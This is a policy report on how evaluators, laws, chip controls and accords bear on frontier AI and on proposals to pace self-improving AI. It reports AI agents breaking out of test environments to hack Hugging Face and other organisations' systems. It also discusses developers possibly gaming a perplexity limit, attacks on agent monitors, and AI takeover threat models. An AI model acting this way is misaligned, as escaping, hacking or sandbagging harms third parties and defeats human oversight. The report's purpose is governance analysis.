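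Putting the promise into practice took longer. In the week before Anthropic announced its arrangement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic became more open as they went on.

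On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it can share details in important cases after internal approval. METR keeps the team separate, so even its researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work.

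Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers:

- At the lowest tier, an organisation investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports on these terms.
- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions.
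- The highest tier adds access like an employee's. In mid-October METR was the only organisation in it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Because of this right, readers at least learned that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

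Amodei's September promise extended access that METR had already been gaining for some time. For a pilot review in 2025, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise its public text accordingly. The September promise may have had a larger effect at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI as having promised a similar approach.

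Security professionals disagreed about how much six evaluators can achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the oversight people have been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replies in effect that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

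Bank examiners also have the backing of a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators. In a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

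## What laws, chip controls and agreements between states have changed

Governments, unlike evaluators invited in by a company, can order the company to change its conduct. Several now have laws meant for frontier developers. How much these laws can affect the path toward superintelligence depends largely on which steps of development they cover.

### What each instrument reaches

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A developer that offers one in the EU has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict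 access to them and fine developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

| Instrument | Steps it reaches | What it requires | Penalty |
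|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Release, and earlier steps for models that reach the EU market; purely internal use is in dispute | Documentation; for the largest models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Release and internal use | A published safety framework, reports on new models, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
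| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US chip export controls | Training and large-scale use in restricted countries | A licence before export | Fines, prison, loss of export rights |
| White House Accord | Training and deployment | Monitoring, audits and board review, all voluntary | None |
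| US–China incident channel | None directly | Lets the governments warn each other | None |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would normally be $1.5 billion, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 would be about $1 million. The EU allows higher fines, up to 7% of turnover, for practices it bans outright. Since 2 December, the banned practices have included AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That ban protects people from a present harm but has no obvious effect on how superintelligence arrives.

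### The gap over internal deployment

Recursive self-improvement would take place inside a company. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and uses it for research. With its help, the developer finishes a second model in June and a third in October, and releases only the third. A rule that takes effect on release would cover only the third model, after the first two had already contributed to the research. Long internal use has a precedent in GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025).

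Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Read literally, this covers a developer that uses its own system in Europe. But for general-purpose *models*, the trained networks around which working systems are built, the same article mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes how someone could argue from this difference in wording that the Act doesn't cover models used only internally.

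The European Commission interprets placing a model on the market more broadly. According to its *General FAQ*, this can include using the model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that writes most of the code for a developer's next product might qualify.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service, and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets both exemptions narrowly, arguing that the first ends when internal deployment begins and that the second doesn't cover a model that also has other uses, such as helping the legal department. But a developer could train a model only to do AI research and claim the second exemption, which would leave the use that matters most for an intelligence explosion outside the Act. It would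 also be hard to show that a model is in use "in the Union" if it runs on American servers and only staff in California use it.

A voluntary Code of Practice makes the EU duties more specific. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of such risks, and signatories have to report whether they use a model to develop other models. These promises can affect a model long before its release, but they concern models that the Act covers, so it is unclear whether they apply to a model that the company never releases.

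SB 53 expressly requires a large developer's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. However, the developer writes the framework it must follow, and the state office that receives the summaries can't order it to stop using a model. Suppose a developer discovers in mid-January that an unreleased model can do nearly all of the developer's research. It might satisfy the reporting rule with a confidential summary at the end of March, after the model has already worked on its successor for ten weeks.

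### The first months of EU enforcement

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 became the first test of the Commission's new powers. In July, OpenAI agents used a previously unknown flaw in software that connected their test environment to the internet to break out and hack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Claude used weak passwords and unprotected access points, which it could reach because the test environments were misconfigured.

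The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. About ten companies with the most advanced models, some of them Chinese, received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had also sent them instructions on how outside evaluation should work (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

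Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and demanded more. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. In early December, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

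Both companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply because the agents escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, and a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply while a model is in testing but do apply if it escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this interpretation, the Act wouldn't apply to a developer with an equally weak test environment whose agents happened not to escape. Bloomberg's sources mention another theory, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission pursued this theory and won, it could examine a developer's precautions before anything escaped.

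The Commission's strongest powers also apply only to the European market. After the incidents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would deprive an American developer of its European customers for that model. The developer could still use the model in California to build the next one, although losing the revenue might make it more careful.

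### What developers have done differently

The best evidence that the laws have had an effect concerns disclosure. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the summer's incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Act may not have been the reason, since both companies also published accounts of the incidents and might have warned European officials anyway. SB 53 had a clearer effect. It led Anthropic to write a second safety framework, though this probably changed the company's documents more than its precautions.

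Incident reporting has gaps as well. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act does not say clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

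So far, there is no documented case of a developer delaying, redesigning or abandoning a training run because one of these laws required it. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed incidents and the companies' own decisions. Fear of a fine may have contributed, but OpenAI had enough reason to secure its test environments after its agents hacked another company. Testing may change first, because the AI Office can now compare what companies do with the instructions it sent them.

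### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal action could end American state AI laws before they have had much effect. Congress can preempt them by passing a law that overrides them, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The Trump administration has opposed them through a December 2025 executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

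Federal pressure can stop or weaken state AI laws without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

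The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, so that more protective state laws would survive. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were ten days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be too long. The full text of the proposal was not yet public at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

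Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports this, citing Politico, and notes that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If Congress passed such requirements, federal law would apply directly to internal deployment.

The November elections make this more likely, though not by much in the short term. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House. Democrats will therefore need Republican support for any law the president opposes.

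Utah representative Doug Fiefia, who wrote his state's failed bill, plans to reintroduce it. He objects to proposals to freeze state AI laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double nine times during such a freeze.

### How the chip controls work

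American export controls restrict hardware, whatever the developer intends to do with it. An exporter needs a licence to send a chip to China if the chip's performance score is too high. The score is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

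312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia's A100 chip scores just above 4,800, the main performance limit in US export controls. The later H100 scores about 15,800, while the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 2,400. The original rules from October 2022 applied only to chips that also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections, and a year later the US government removed the connection-speed condition.

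Developers need chips to run models as well as to train them. A company that wants 10,000 AI agents to work on research at once needs enough hardware for all of them. Export controls can therefore limit how far a Chinese company automates its own research, even if it never releases a product. The EU and state laws do not limit how far any company automates its research.

Chip controls have changed with politics. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, which has the same score as the H100, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. According to Lau and colleagues, none of these chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

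Chinese developers can also rent computing power abroad. A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet using chips bought by a data centre in Malaysia, so no chip enters China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to deal with this loophole. A week later it put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which names organisations that can't receive certain American goods without a licence. Members of both parties also want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them, which would make it harder for a later president to relax the controls.

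### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It compared when each country's models first reached the same score on its capabilities index. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. The two estimates partly measure the same thing, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Both gaps may have changed since then.

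Measurements based on public models can underestimate the American lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it internally for six months and releases it in July. A Chinese company finishes an equally capable model the following January and releases it in February. The releases are seven months apart, but the American company had its model a year earlier. If AI is speeding up research, the months of internal use may be the most valuable part of the lead.

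The gap between closed and open-weight models limits what any national law can achieve. If a developer restricts a model's hacking ability to trusted users, defenders have a head start only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. At the measured gap, that would be four to eight months later.

### Slowing China or spurring substitutes

The measured lag doesn't show how much the controls have achieved, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave some direct evidence that the controls cause difficulty when he said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

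A shortage of chips could delay a developer. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a developer that always has a quarter of the leader's computing power reaches each scale of training run one year after the leader, and a developer with half reaches it six months after. Better training methods and lessons from the leader's published work can make up part of the difference.

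Critics reply that the controls have encouraged China to become independent. DeepSeek wrote software that got more out of chips with slower connections, and other developers could copy its methods. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier such as Huawei, and those sales give Huawei money and experience for its next chip.

The H200 decision supports part of this argument. The United States had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but none had shipped by May. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the H200 was not permitted. The Chinese government seemed willing to accept a shortage of computing power to protect its chip industry. This doesn't show that Chinese chips are good enough to replace Nvidia's. China's manufacturers still can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it harder for them to produce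 comparable chips in large numbers.

U.S. chip controls could slow China for several years and then lose their effect. Suppose they work until 2031. If someone builds superintelligence in 2029, the controls may influence who builds it. If no one builds it until 2036, their main result may be a second chip industry that the United States can't restrict. The case for chip controls is therefore stronger if superintelligence is near.

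### The White House Accord

In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, partly to stop the models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Each company is also to have an outside auditor and an internal team that checks the monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An independent board committee is to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

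The Accord explicitly covers training, so in one respect its scope is wider than the EU Act's. But it has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump described it only as "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators also question how strict and clear the controls are.

So far the Accord has produced deadlines. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that each company would set up its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but they may learn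 little about what the auditor can see. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators before the Accord existed, so the Accord may change more at companies that had made no such promise.

The Accord could gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The commission might have a case against a company that told customers it followed the Accord while ignoring its auditor, though this is untested. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI, and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February.

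### The channel between the United States and China

The incident channel that the two governments announced in September has even less legal force than the Accord. Amodei wants the United States to pursue such cooperation while keeping its chip controls. Axios reported in September that the two countries would hold another exchange by November. The American government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue.

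A hotline between two countries could be useful if AI agents escaped from a company in one and attacked computers in the other. The government under attack might think the attack was deliberate. A quick message that the company had lost control of its agents could prevent retaliation, provided the other side believed it. This would matter even more if the agents had reached a power grid or a military network.

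Earlier hotlines show that such a channel works only if both sides want to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and their leaders used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East. Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries have been less reliable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A government might also hesitate to report an AI incident because doing so would reveal how capable its country's models are.

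### Powers in use and powers in reserve

Chip controls already affect the path toward superintelligence by limiting how much computing power Chinese developers can obtain. This probably influences who leads, although nobody knows by how much. There is little evidence that the safety laws have changed the speed of development or whether safeguards will arrive before superintelligence.

Those laws have created powers and institutions that governments could use later. The AI Office can now demand documents and impose fines. It has launched a reporting tool for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support its evaluations. California will receive regular summaries of internal risks that it would not otherwise have seen. If Congress later regulates recursive self-improvement, officials will have some experience with frontier developers and some idea of what to ask them.

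The Commission's powers may still prove too slow. If it opens formal proceedings in December or January, that will be five or six months after the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime. Officials could act faster in an emergency, but only if they knew about it, and they know least about models that companies use only internally.

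## Limits on the pace of AI that improves itself

An intelligence explosion would begin with models that companies use internally, and most current rules barely cover those models. In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees proposed ways to slow self-improving AI or cap its capabilities. Other people want to prohibit superintelligence altogether.

### The employees' request

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that once AI research is automated, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

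The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They pointed out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier. People who want a slowdown now and people who only want to be prepared could both sign, which may be why the list is broad. It includes Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who also signed, added that a pacing effort has to be international and that a badly implemented one could make things worse.

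In June, according to Scientific American, Anthropic had proposed a similar global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic's later six-week training delay counts somewhat against his view, but it is a small sacrifice compared with what a global mechanism might require.

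### Amodei's five principles

In September, Amodei mentioned a speed limit on recursive self-improvement only as a possible subject for global talks, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. By 30 November he wanted Congress to write one into American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five parts of his proposal:

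- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models and could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

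The first three would legally require things that some companies already do. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. According to thezvi, Amodei doesn't think that obeying the federal law should protect a careless company from lawsuits.

The speed limit is the newest part. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and keeps the chain reaction from accelerating. The wait would also give people time to study each new model. The fifth principle is less specific. Common Dreams describes it as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further.

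Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait, which it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the wait, staff may still use the new model for alignment, security and other safety work. This exemption could be valuable because the newest model may be the best at safety research. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

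The exemption is also a possible loophole. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. The word "significantly" creates another loophole. A developer could train ten models, each 5% better than the last on some index, and claim that none was a significant advance, even though the tenth would be 63% better than the model the developer started with. A law could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

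### Working the waiting period through

The effect of a wait is easiest to see in the imaginary series of AI generations in which the first takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The following figures give the number of months until the tenth generation may begin work on its successor. They illustrate how the rule works and are not a forecast.

| Wait after each generation | Research stops during the wait | Research continues on older models |
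|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 14 days | 17 | 14 |
| 60 days | 32 | 19 |
| 90 days | 42 | 22 |

If research stops during each wait, the rule adds ten waits to the original 12 months. Each wait slows development proportionally more as the generations get shorter. A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by about 8%, but it makes the tenth generation, which would otherwise take less than nine hours, about 40 times as long. A waiting period therefore slows runaway self-improvement far more than it slows development at today's speed.

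Amodei's proposal would still allow research during the wait, because it restricts only the newest model and a developer could keep using the previous one. Suppose each older model can do the same research as its successor at half the speed, and the wait is 60 days, or about 2 months. The first generation is ready after 6 months. Its predecessor then does a third of the work on the second generation during the 2-month wait. The first generation does the rest in another 2 months, so the second is ready after 10 months, instead of the 11 it would take if research stopped during the wait.

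Later the loss is much greater, because older models finish new generations while the previous ones are still waiting. By month 17 the tenth generation exists, but the newest model allowed to do research is the fifth. The rule has then delayed the tenth generation's research by about 7 months instead of 20. It has also created a stock of finished models, so if a government repealed the rule then, the developer could move up five generations in a day.

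Lawmakers could reduce this problem by barring developers from finishing a new generation until the previous one has completed its wait. With a 60-day wait, the total would then rise from 19 months to about 28. Older models may also be unable to do some of the work at any speed. In that case, the true delay would be closer to the delay if research stopped during the wait.

Developers that the rule doesn't cover also shorten the delay. Suppose Anthropic alone observes 14-day waits, stops research during them, and needs 17 months to reach a tenth-generation model. A rival three months behind, with the same series and no waits, gets there after 15 months. The world's first tenth-generation model then arrives three months later than it would have without the rule, instead of five. If an American law imposed 60-day waits but a Chinese developer nine months behind had none, that developer would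 finish after 21 months and the Americans after 32.

In this model, the delay cannot exceed the lead over the nearest unregulated competitor that develops at the same pace. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A national law could therefore gain more time than a company's promise, but the larger gains in the table require an international rule or a way to slow Chinese developers. Amodei therefore wants to combine the speed limit with chip controls, a ban on remote access to data centres, and better protection for weights and research secrets.

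### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders propose to limit AI's intelligence as well as the pace of its improvement. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They reason that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

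Such a limit requires a measure of intelligence. Pachocki proposes one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published on 22 November. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well these predictions match the text:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

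Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. For two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI measures this on data it keeps out of training, mainly its own code. The third column below converts Pachocki's figures into the geometric mean of the probabilities, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

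| Model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects the next level of AI to bring further transformative abilities, but he doesn't know which. He thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, and that alignment research is unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for crossing it is the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs check a model's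 written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

He names four weaknesses of the measure himself. Developers test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses improvements made after pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning behind much recent progress. Finally, real text is never completely predictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error in GPT-3.5, and a similar-sized step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove nearly half of the avoidable error that remains.

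The most serious problem with a limit on perplexity is that it neglects later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit just below GPT-4's score might have let all of that progress through. OpenAI proposes using perplexity together with other evaluations, which would help only if those evaluations had limits of their own.

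Different companies' language models are hard to compare partly because they divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. The two predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second a perplexity of 4. Dividing the total log loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this part of the problem, but differences in the test data would remain.

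Companies normally want high test scores, but a limit would also give a company close to it a reason to make its model look less capable. The company could choose text that its model predicts badly, or add slight random noise to the predictions during the test. To prevent this, an outside body would have to hold the test data and examine the model itself. The proposal does not yet include a rule. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), OpenAI has not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki set no first limit and no date.

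### Prohibition and caps on computing power

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Casar and Sanders's bill would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to meeting the first condition. They argue that developers don't write a model's goals but train it until it behaves well in training, so its real goals are likely to differ from the intended ones. A superintelligence with different goals would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from stopping it. Engineers usually learn from failures, but in their view the first serious failure here would kill everyone. The argument depends heavily on whether methods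 that work on weaker models will also work on a superintelligence. Amodei believes careful developers can manage this, and has promised to stop if he ever concludes otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time if he were wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to put powerful chips everywhere under international monitoring. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best 2024 chips, because nobody knows how little hardware would be enough. Their institute's November 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

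The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes much higher caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit training to 10^27 operations per model and running a model to 10^20 operations per second. That speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a training run using all of them would reach the training cap in 116 days. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, while allowing powerful tools that lack at least one of these qualities.

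Because training methods keep improving, authorities would have to keep lowering any cap on computing power or restrict research into efficient methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares also propose. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity, who would rather base limits on perplexity than on computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

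A cap on training alone would also let chips accumulate until the cap was lifted. Aguirre's limit on the speed of running a model reduces this danger by restricting what a single system can do with those chips. A company could still run many separate systems below the limit. Monitoring every large stock of chips, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, would address that problem, but only if governments kept monitoring after the halt ended.

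People could also limit what an AI system controls and knows instead of how intelligent it is. For instance, a very intelligent chemistry model might design medicines without being able to use the internet, order materials or find out how its operators monitor it. An inspector can check a list of permissions more easily than a level of intelligence, and patients would still get the medicines. But a sufficiently intelligent system might work out facts that people had withheld, or persuade someone to give it access, as Vinge's prisoners did. The approach is especially unsuitable for AI research, because a model that helps to build its successor has to know how developers train and test AI.

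Some people who don't want a permanent ban on AI still think it now needs more than a limit on its pace. Christiano said in November that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state (thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That concern applies only if some countries don't join the pause, and thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support one that all countries join.

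### Whether anyone could check compliance

A rule about how a company uses its own models is hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic can see whether it respects the 14-day wait, and only Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety work. The newsletter adds that outsiders can't verify the six-week training delay either, because they never saw the original schedule. It still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since the company mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

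Embedded evaluators could check whether a company observed a waiting period if they had access to its server logs. The logs can record which model each research agent uses, and evaluators could compare them with the date the model's training ended. They could also review a sample of the work the company describes as safety work. This would be feasible inside one cooperative company but much harder across the industry, because evaluators would need enough staff to notice unrecorded use.

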